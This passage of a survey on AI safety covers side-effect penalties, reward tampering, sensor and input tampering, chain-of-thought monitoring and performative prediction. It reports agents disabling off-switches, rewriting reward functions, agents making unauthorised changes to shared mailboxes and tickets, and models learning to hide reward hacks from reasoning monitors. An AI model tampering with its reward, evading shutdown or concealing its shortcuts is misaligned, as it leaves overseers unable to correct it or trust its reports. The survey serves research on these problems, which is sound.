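It is also unclear what should count as doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a safe policy, and doing nothing is unsafe if the agent is driving a car on a highway. The 2020 paper, however, only requires a baseline to represent what happens by default, since it is used to filter out events the agent did not cause. That is reasonable for the sushi but works badly for the car. The 2018 paper acknowledges that if letting go of the wheel always leads to a crash, a driving agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

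### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Conservative Agency* replaces reachable states with achievable goals, in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is proportional to

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the discounted reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i. Breaking a machine changes many of these values at once, probably including the value of whatever the designers really wanted. The absolute value means that gains also count, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds with thirty random auxiliary goals, and it produced the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability with the inaction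 baseline failed in two, where it disabled the off-switch and put a rescued vase back on the belt. Penalising gains has a cost, since it can also discourage an agent from making improvements that nobody asked for but everybody would welcome.

### A shelf that was going to fall

All these inaction baselines assume the agent knows what would happen if it did nothing. A constructed example shows what can go wrong when the agent learns this from other people's records.

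A warehouse robot has the logs of human operators. Each shelf has a 20% chance of being unstable. An unstable shelf falls with probability 0.9 if nobody acts and 0.1 if someone braces it, and a stable shelf never falls. The operators could see which shelves wobbled. They waited on 95% of the stable shelves and 5% of the unstable ones, and braced the rest. The logs record what the operators did and whether the shelf fell, but not whether it wobbled.

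The operators left 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of all shelves alone, and the unstable ones among these made up only 1% of all shelves. So

P(fall | wait) = (0.01 × 0.9) / 0.77 ≈ 1.2%

P(fall | do(wait)) = 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

The same calculation for bracing gives the second row of this table:

| | Falls in the logs | Falls if the robot does this to every shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.2% | 18% |
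| Brace | 8.3% | 2% |

Suppose the robot fetches boxes by driving past the shelves without touching them. Its trips are unrelated to the shelves' condition, so it correctly learns that a shelf falls on 18% of trips. Because the baseline is 1.2%, driving appears to cause about 17 falls per hundred trips. The robot therefore incurs a penalty for harm it did not cause, and if β is large enough, it will stop fetching boxes. The robot also undervalues bracing, which prevents 16 falls per hundred shelves but appears from the logs to cause 7.

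If the operators had the opposite habit, the error would be reversed. Suppose a safety rule told them to keep away from wobbling shelves, so they left alone 95% of the unstable shelves and 5% of the stable ones. Then (0.19 × 0.9)/0.23, or 74%, of the shelves they left alone would have fallen. A robot that rammed shelves and brought down half of them would appear to prevent falls, and a penalty that counted only losses would be zero, although the robot had raised the rate from 18% to 50%.

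A sensor that detected wobbling would solve the problem in principle, because the robot could then make separate estimates for stable and unstable shelves. But in the first set of logs, only ten shelves in a thousand were both unstable and left alone, so the robot would have little data on the case that matters most. Leaving shelves alone at random would measure the baseline directly, but that would mean about 180 falls per thousand shelves.

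Even with a correct model, an agent can receive a false penalty if the penalty compares single outcomes. Suppose the robot simulates one day without itself, and the simulation redraws the shelf's condition at random. The real shelf will fall while the simulated one stands about 15% of the time (0.18 × 0.82), even if the robot has no effect on either. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing each outcome's probability under the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, which would make this difference zero. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this. Running both branches with the same random noise, as Resani and Shi did for their world models, also avoids the problem, but it requires a simulator.

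### Where the baseline came from

Most agents in the early experiments did not have to learn a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and left learning it to future work. Most of the agents in *Conservative Agency* also planned with perfect models. One version learned everything from experience, and it passed four of the five tests but failed the other by disabling its off-switch.

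That failure came from comparing the wrong alternatives. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing auxiliary goal i as well as possible. If the switch still works one step later, the best way to pursue the goal is to disable the switch then. The penalty therefore compared disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, and there was almost no difference. In Turner and colleagues' simplified version, with staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty is 1. If it compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, it would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount they used. The learned values could be perfectly accurate and still give this result, because the penalty uses them to measure the effect of a one-step delay, while the designer cares about the effect of avoiding shutdown.

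The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues has the most direct test of a learned baseline. Its method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent estimated the effect of doing nothing from its own experience of pausing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never paused. The results were similar to those with an exact model. In the sushi world, the agent with a baseline went straight to its goal, while the agent without one interfered.

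Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the penalty in a much larger setting, SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die according to their neighbours. A neural network learned the value of each action, including doing nothing, for a single auxiliary goal. On a task with randomly appearing cells, the penalty reduced side effects by 61% and raised the reward by 11%, compared with an agent that had no penalty. On another task it reduced side effects by only about a quarter, and on a third it reduced them by 37% but lowered the reward.

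These results show that an agent can learn a useful baseline, but they don't test the problem with the shelves. Each agent learned from its own behaviour, so its decisions to pause could not depend on anything hidden from it. When a robot is trained on the records of better-informed people, their decisions to pause may depend on things the robot can't observe. In later work, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still subtracts the estimated value of doing nothing, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same form of penalty for language-model agents, with overseers' scores in place of learned values.

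### Agents with office tools

Language-model agents now make changes to mailboxes, calendars and databases that people share. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that measures how often they change something without permission. Its 201 tasks use simulated email, calendar and ticket tools. Only the agent changes anything in the simulation, so the benchmark doesn't need to estimate what would have happened if the agent had not acted. A program compares the agent's changes with a list of those the user authorised.

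Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The eleven did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint. Four models sent the reply and also added a comment to a related internal ticket.

Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but 192 of these 252 runs came from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when two emails fit. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user meant, and any change it makes before asking is a violation. These tasks have no other goal, so every run on them counts as successful. On the remaining tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included a violation.

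The benchmark measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it was harmful, and people sometimes disagree about what was permitted. Three annotators judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority judgment matched the benchmark's verdict on 72 of those.

In most of these failures, the agent is probably wrong about what the user wanted or allowed, not about what its action does. An agent that forwards one of Alice's two emails may know exactly what forwarding does, and the agent that comments on a ticket presumably expects a comment to appear. A side-effect penalty would not help much here, because the requested reply and the unrequested comment both depart from doing nothing, and neither is obviously the larger departure.

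Some cases are less clear. When a user asked to move a meeting that included people from outside the company, some agents sent those people invitations the user had not requested. An agent might do this because it thinks the guests ought to know, or because it doesn't realise that a certain setting sends invitations. Asking it to list the consequences of each call beforehand would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers tried something similar with three models, telling them to list their intended changes before making any. Violations fell for all three, but the drop was statistically significant for only one. Telling the models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the company or changing something the user had not named worked better. It cut violations by 52–71%, though task completion rates fell by 13–17 percentage points. This also suggests that acting without permission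 was a larger problem than misjudging effects, although a model that asks first will avoid some mistakes about effects too.

Other failures do involve a wrong belief about effects. Li (2026), cited in Kovalenko and Redchych's *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (2026), found that leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. An agent that sends a second payment because it has not yet seen the first go through is acting on a wrong estimate of what its first action did.

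Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach small models about effects directly. Every tool in their simulated office is labeled by whether it only computes, reads data, makes a change that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program uses these labels to check whether an agent asked for confirmation before each irreversible action. Fine-tuning the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on correct examples raised its success rate on the office tasks from 53% to 99%. In 498 tasks, the original model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation, and the first trained version took none.

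Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the models an online shop whose tools had not appeared in training. Training raised the success rate from 74% to as much as 83%, but it also raised the number of unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds from 7 in 547 tasks to between 24 and 37, depending on the training data. The original model usually asked before spending money, so it had apparently already recognised that a purchase was serious. According to them, training had tied the habit of asking to the names of the office tools. This is a form of causal confusion, because the names only correlated with the property that made confirmation necessary.

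The trained models had not seen the effect labels, so Kovalenko and Redchych trained another version with the labels written into the tool descriptions and some tools renamed. Unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. Telling a small model what a tool does was evidently not enough to make its behaviour depend on that information. Tests on the office tools alone would have missed this, because the trained models almost always did the right thing with those tools.

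## When does an agent treat its reward as something it can change?

The office agents could change emails and orders, but not the program that scored their work. If an agent's actions can also change its score directly, an accurate model of what those actions cause will include that effect. The agent may then find that changing the score is easier than doing the task.

Reward tampering means raising the measured reward by changing the process that produces it instead of by doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent could rewrite this program or overwrite its output, much as rats in a 1954 experiment kept pressing a button that stimulated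 the pleasure centre of their brains and forgot to eat. If the reward function learns from people's feedback, the agent could also influence that feedback or avoid the people who give it. Tampering with the inputs means giving the unchanged program false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stop driving.

The robot arm that learned to spin was not tampering, because it did not change its faulty reward model. A better reward model would have fixed the arm's behaviour, but an agent that can replace its reward function can replace a good one as easily as a bad one.

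### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse reward tampering. These are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, which here is the reward it receives. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. The agent's decision must be able to change the variable, and the change must raise its utility. On the diagram, the variable therefore has to lie on a path of arrows from a decision to the utility. A simple tampering problem has two such paths:

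decision → state of the world → reward

decision → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state of the world, but the diagram shows that it may also gain by changing the reward function.

A path is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient, because an arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another. For example, the agent would gain nothing by changing a reward function that already gave every state the maximum reward.

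Sometimes a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, as with a thermometer that the agent reads before deciding whether to heat a room. The agent can then gain by making the thermometer more accurate, but not by pushing its reading up or down.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small gridworld. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

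reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so d should be +1 and r should be −1, but the program starts with these values reversed. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each flip the sign of one value when the agent steps on them. With one diamond and two rocks, the main options are:

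| What the agent does first | d | r | What it then collects | Measured reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flips d | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent that plans well will flip d and collect everything if it has enough time for the detour to increase its total reward. The agent treats the square that flips d like any other square with a useful effect. Stepping on it counts as tampering only because the designers regard d and r as part of the reward function, so someone given only a list of the game's states and actions could not identify the tampering.

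### Judging the future by today's reward

One remedy is for the agent to score predicted future states with its current reward function. It then maximises Σ R(Sₜ; θ_now) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and θ stands for the values of d and r. Flipping d changes the later θ but not θ_now, so it no longer raises the total directly. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for programs that can rewrite themselves.

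The agent's later decisions will still depend on its later reward function. If the agent takes this into account when choosing what to do now, it has a reason to protect its current reward function. In the gridworld, such an agent avoids the user and collects both rocks, which is the worst outcome for the user in the table.

Alternatively, the agent can plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later choices. It then has no reason to change or protect that function. In the gridworld, the user stands on the agent's direct route, so the agent walks through, receives the correction and collects the diamond. But this design doesn't make the agent seek correction, so if the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have kept collecting rocks.

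Some ordinary learning algorithms may already behave in one of these ways. Q-learning values each action as if the best possible actions will follow, which may make the agent indifferent to later changes in its reward. SARSA values each action by what the agent actually does next, and some versions of it may instead lead the agent to favour protecting its current reward.

An agent that doesn't protect its reward function from the user doesn't protect it from accidents either. It also plans on the false assumption that its reward function won't change, so it may spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, another hour moving them out. The incentive to change the reward function returns if the function affects the world by some other route. For example, if other agents can read the function, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

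The method also needs a model that predicts future states of the world. Planners that use partial models to predict only rewards have no predicted states to score. They forecast the measured reward, including any increase from tampering.

### Putting the target out of reach

A different approach, direct learning, gives the agent a goal it can't influence, which is whatever the user really wants. The user's feedback is only evidence about that goal. Changing the feedback doesn't change the goal, so the agent can gain only by making the feedback more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond.

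Whether an agent treats its reward as something it can change depends on how it interprets feedback. Suppose it initially thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Users state their real preference 95% of the time when left alone, but when the agent pressures them, they say "rocks" 95% of the time whatever they want. If the agent pressures a user who then says "rocks", it should still put the chance that the user wants rocks at 50%, because its own action produced the answer. An agent that ignores the effect of pressure will become 95% sure that the user wants rocks. This agent has no reason to apply pressure deliberately, but if it does so by accident, it will mislead itself much as Ortega and colleagues' imitators did.

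The agent never observes what the user really wants, so it can't learn the right interpretation from experience alone, and its designers have to supply one. If they choose the wrong interpretation, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An incentive to gather information can also be harmful. For example, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

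Another option is to use the reward function that the agent would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent's actions can't change what would have happened under that policy. But like a side-effect penalty, this requires the agent to predict an alternative it didn't observe, and a hidden confounder can make that prediction wrong. The agent may also ignore a legitimate correction. If it breaks something and the user changes the reward in response, the agent has no reason to adopt the change, because it would not have happened under the safe policy.

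Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn from a source it can't influence and be indifferent to the user changing how that learning works. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off without resistance.

### What if the sensor is wrong?

These designs protect the reward function, but an agent could still give it false information. In a second gridworld, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and it gets the highest reward by filling its view with them. This also blinds the agent if it navigates with the same camera, which gives it a reason not to cover the lens that it wouldn't have if it used a separate camera for navigation.

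A reward function that looks at the agent's whole history could solve this problem by rewarding only one sequence of actions known to complete the task, but anyone who could write that function could program the sequence directly. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed the more practical alternative of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what the camera shows. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds can work out that it hasn't collected any real ones.

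The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One network might represent 90% confidence in a proposition as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and further training could change a network's encoding. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent may gain reward by entering them. Everitt and colleagues also note that training a network to predict observations encourages it to represent the true state of the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that state.

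Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report information it has, even when people can't check the answer. Suppose a network predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief takes a diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. An accurate predictor will predict that the camera keeps showing a diamond. It may also encode that the diamond is gone, because this helps it predict what the camera will show if the photograph falls down. The overseers want to train a second network, a reporter, to read the predictor's activations and report whether the diamond is there.

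Training may produce a reporter that answers with what a person watching the camera would believe, instead of with the information in the predictor. If nobody altered the camera in the training data, both kinds of reporter are always right. If thieves fooled the labellers in 1% of cases, the accurate reporter matches only 99% of the labels, while the one that imitates people matches them all. More labels of the same kind would make training favour the reporter that imitates people even more strongly.

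Overseers can reduce this ambiguity by experiment, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. For example, overseers can put photographs in front of some cameras, label those cases correctly, and train the reporter on them. But they can stage only the alterations they have thought of, so a reporter that learns to recognise photographs may still give the wrong answer when someone replaces the video feed.

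### Does reward follow the task or the signal?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that the problem remains even if people can measure exactly what they want. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know how the world works, so it has to learn which actions raise the reward.

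The agent's reward may depend on how good the world is, or on the number that reaches it through the camera. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, because they predict the same reward as long as the equipment works normally. The agent can find out which is right only by intervening, for example by making the camera send a 1 when the box shows something else.

A simple calculation shows when this test would be worthwhile. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.8 per step and n steps remain. If reward follows the signal, tampering will earn 1 on every remaining step. If it follows the state of the world, the agent expects to earn nothing during the test and then return to work. With p as the probability that reward follows the signal, the test is worth trying if

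p × 0.2n > (1 − p) × 0.8.

With one step left, the agent runs the test only if p is above 80%. With ten steps left, 29% is enough, and with a thousand, 0.4%. An agent that plans far ahead may therefore run the test even if it thinks tampering will almost certainly fail.

The test would also succeed, because the agent's reward does arrive through the signal. This problem is harder to train away than the one in CoinRun, where designers can move the coin away from the wall, because any reward they give must reach the agent through some signal. If they punish a staged attempt at tampering, the punishment is also a signal, so the agent may conclude only that it interfered with the wrong part of the equipment.

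The argument assumes that the agent learns its goal from observations, plans to get more reward over a long period, and considers the hypothesis about the signal without a strong built-in bias against it. It also assumes that the agent can intervene and expects to lose little by testing the hypothesis. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues also conclude that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. That is a much stronger claim, since an agent could interfere with one camera without being able to defeat everyone who tried to repair it.

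Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem but have concerns about all of them. The calculation shows that a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards, would need to be much more confident before trying the test, but such an agent would also be worse at long tasks. A risk-averse agent could judge each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible, and would then avoid the test as long as it thought reward might depend on the state of the world. Imitation learning avoids planning for reward, but it brings back the problem of an imitator that knows less than its expert.

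A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, but the network doesn't have to represent reward or plan to get it. Reward shaped the behaviour of the CoinRun agents, for example, but they ended up running to a wall. If tampering never earned reward in training, an agent like this may have no reason to try it.

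The objection refutes the claim that every capable system trained with reward will tamper, but some still might. A model trained on thousands of different tasks might learn that they all involve satisfying the grader. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario it is in "metagaming", and notes that it can be hard to tell whether such reasoning reflects a final goal or a means to another one. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, holds a similar view, according to an episode summary for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. Schoen cites evidence suggesting that current models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and are not plotting toward a lasting goal, but warns that a model with a long-term goal could behave in exactly the same way during a test.

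### When does a better causal model make an agent more dangerous?

An agent's causal mistakes can hide an opportunity to tamper. In a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot earns reward on days when its dirt sensor reads clean. The sensor has a normal and a low sensitivity setting. Builders work in the building on 20% of days, and technicians switch the sensor to low only on those days. The robot has the technicians' logs, which don't record the builders' presence.

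On days with building work, the sensor reads clean 10% of the time at normal sensitivity and 60% at low. On other days, the figures are 80% and 100%.

| | Reads clean in the logs | Reads clean if the robot always uses this setting |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sensitivity | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 80% = 66% |
| Low sensitivity | 60% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100% = 92% |

A robot that confuses observing with intervening will predict that switching the sensor to low sensitivity lowers its reward, so it will leave the sensor alone. A robot with the correct causal model will predict that the switch raises its reward by 26 percentage points, so it will tamper with the sensor if it maximises the sensor reading.

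The same confusion can also cause tampering. Suppose the technicians disconnect the sensor's fault alarm for inspection only after professional cleaners have visited, when the sensor nearly always reads clean. A confused robot may disconnect the alarm because disconnection coincides with high reward in the logs. This wouldn't increase its reward, but it would leave its overseers without warning of faults. A better causal model would prevent this mistake and would also let the robot predict that lowering the sensor's sensitivity would increase its reward.

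Whether the more accurate robot is safer therefore depends on what it optimises. If it scores its plans by how much dirt it predicts will be on the floor, it has no reason to change the sensitivity setting, because it predicts that doing so won't remove any dirt. It needs an accurate causal model to predict this. But an overseer who sees a less capable robot leave the sensor alone can't tell whether it has a safe goal or hasn't learned that changing the setting could raise its reward.

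### What have experiments found?

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of older safety gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them. In a game that measures whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked onto the square and, after being shut down, concluded that it had picked the item up.

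In the game closest to input tampering, the agent's task is to water tomatoes, but it can also alter its own view so that dry tomatoes look watered. The measured reward counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent, while a hidden score counts those it has really watered.

| | Measured reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
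| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gaps are consistent with an agent exploiting its altered view, but they don't show that it did so intentionally. The prompts gave the models the grid and the available actions without explaining the task or the reward, so a model could have altered its view without understanding what it was doing. The models tested are also not the leading ones of late 2026.

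In another game, the agent should complete laps of a track. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct this raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, though the Thinking version scored 48 without being told. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one rewarding square, which Çağatan and Zhao count as reward hacking. But this earned less measured reward than completing laps did, 9 compared with the Thinking model's 24.

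Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the measured reward. This widened the gap between measured reward and hidden performance. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration and more precise credit for individual actions did not solve the problem.

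In the best-known experiment on tampering by language models, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to exploit. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, although nobody had trained them to. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining the models to stop exploiting the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

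This study shows that a habit of exploiting badly specified rewards can develop into tampering with the reward itself. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers chose tasks that would encourage it. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of behaviour that could contribute to a loss of human control, including this one and another on reward hacking. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. The other study looked at models that exploited the rules of a task, so the assessment includes only one direct demonstration of reward tampering. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

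### When the overseer pushes the needle

Overseers can also confuse observing with intervening. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check that text for signs of reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly. *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than watching only the model's actions and answers.

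An overseer might then try to prevent shortcuts by penalising any reasoning that mentions them. But the shortcut causes the mention, not the other way round, so a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by continuing to use it without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates how training affects a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

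If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 1,000 hacks at the beginning there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. An overseer who counted only hacking terms would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, made the model mention its shortcuts less.

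*CoT Monitoring* found that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when optimisation was light. Under enough optimisation pressure, however, models learned to hide their intentions, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

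## What happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts?

An oracle is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions, a restriction meant to stop it from tampering with the world. But people act on its answers, so publishing a forecast is an intervention, even if the oracle learned only by observing.

A performative prediction is one whose publication or use changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can make the jam it predicts less likely, because drivers avoid that road. In both cases the forecaster needs P(y | do(publish p)), the probability of outcome y when forecast p is published, but old records only show what happened under earlier forecasts or with no forecast.

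The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. Herbert Simon and others replied in 1954 that a forecast can allow for this reaction (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). If small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the reaction, at least one forecast will still be right after publication.

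### Forecasting a bank run

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of p changes that chance to 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. The only self-consistent forecast here is 50%, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If a forecast can't affect the outcome, reporting the true probability minimizes the expected error. Here, the expected error is 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which is highest at the self-consistent forecast.

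| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A forecaster that exploits its influence will therefore announce a 0% or 100% chance of a bank run. It scores equally well whether it calms the depositors or causes the run.

Perdomo proves that a calibrated forecast, one that matches the observed frequencies, can be the worst choice in this sense. In his example, forecasts near 50% have an expected error of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% or 100% have an error of 0.01.

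*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, meaning that it almost never matches the probability that results from announcing it. In one of the paper's examples, a forecast of a bank run is self-consistent at 10%, 60% and 90%. If we score forecasts by squared error, the best one is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected error of 0.054. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, with an expected error of 0.078, so a forecaster gets a better score by making a run likely.

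Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one when a question has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible in general for three or more outcomes.

### Incentives that training can hide

A forecaster may never learn from ordinary training that its forecasts affect its own score. Suppose it announces 10%, observes runs at 18% of such banks, retrains and announces 18%. The rate then rises to 24.4%, and with further retraining the forecasts gradually approach 50%. Each round of training fits outcomes that have already happened, so it can't reward a forecast for changing them. But the process still raises the chance of a run from 10% toward 50%.

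Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is well behaved. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. For example, if announcing a probability above 50% guarantees that an event won't happen and announcing one below 50% guarantees that it will, the model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

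*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when training leads a learner to exploit such opportunities. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. The learner has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its performance, but the incentive is hidden if training doesn't lead the learner to exploit it. A causal influence diagram can therefore reveal an incentive that a particular training method never leads the learner to exploit.

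In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in this round and reduces it by 1 in the next.

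Learners trained by gradient descent, which adjusts predictions to reduce the current error, learned to predict zero as intended. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same error measure but added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often began to predict high values for the second number. Doing this made a copy's later task easier, so copies that did it tended to survive.

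In another test, an agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and was supposed to care only about its immediate reward:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next, so an agent that ignores the future should defect. Population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Q-learning also did so in three of five runs, although it had no second layer of training and gave no weight to future rewards.

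The Q-learning failures come from confusing observing with intervening. When an agent that rarely changes its behaviour cooperates, it usually cooperated the previous time too. If consecutive actions match 90% of the time, the average reward is −0.1 after cooperating and −0.4 after defecting. Cooperating appears better because it is evidence that the agent cooperated before, just as the forest agent's hug was evidence of a teddy bear.

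Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users became more or less likely to return depending on whether the articles interested them. The system could predict clicks more accurately either by learning about its users or by changing which users returned and what they liked. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed interests more overall.

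The simulation would produce some drift under any training method, so the relevant comparison is between population-based and ordinary training at the same accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift above 60% accuracy but less below it, which suggests that a test on a weak recommender could miss the problem.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that any change one learner causes benefits another. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

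### When people's preferences change

A recommender that changes what people like also changes the standard they use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. Showing him this content gives a reward of −100 while he has his original preferences and 100 at every step afterwards. The total over three steps is 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

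A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but short-term planning can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later reduces users' trust in the recommendations, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

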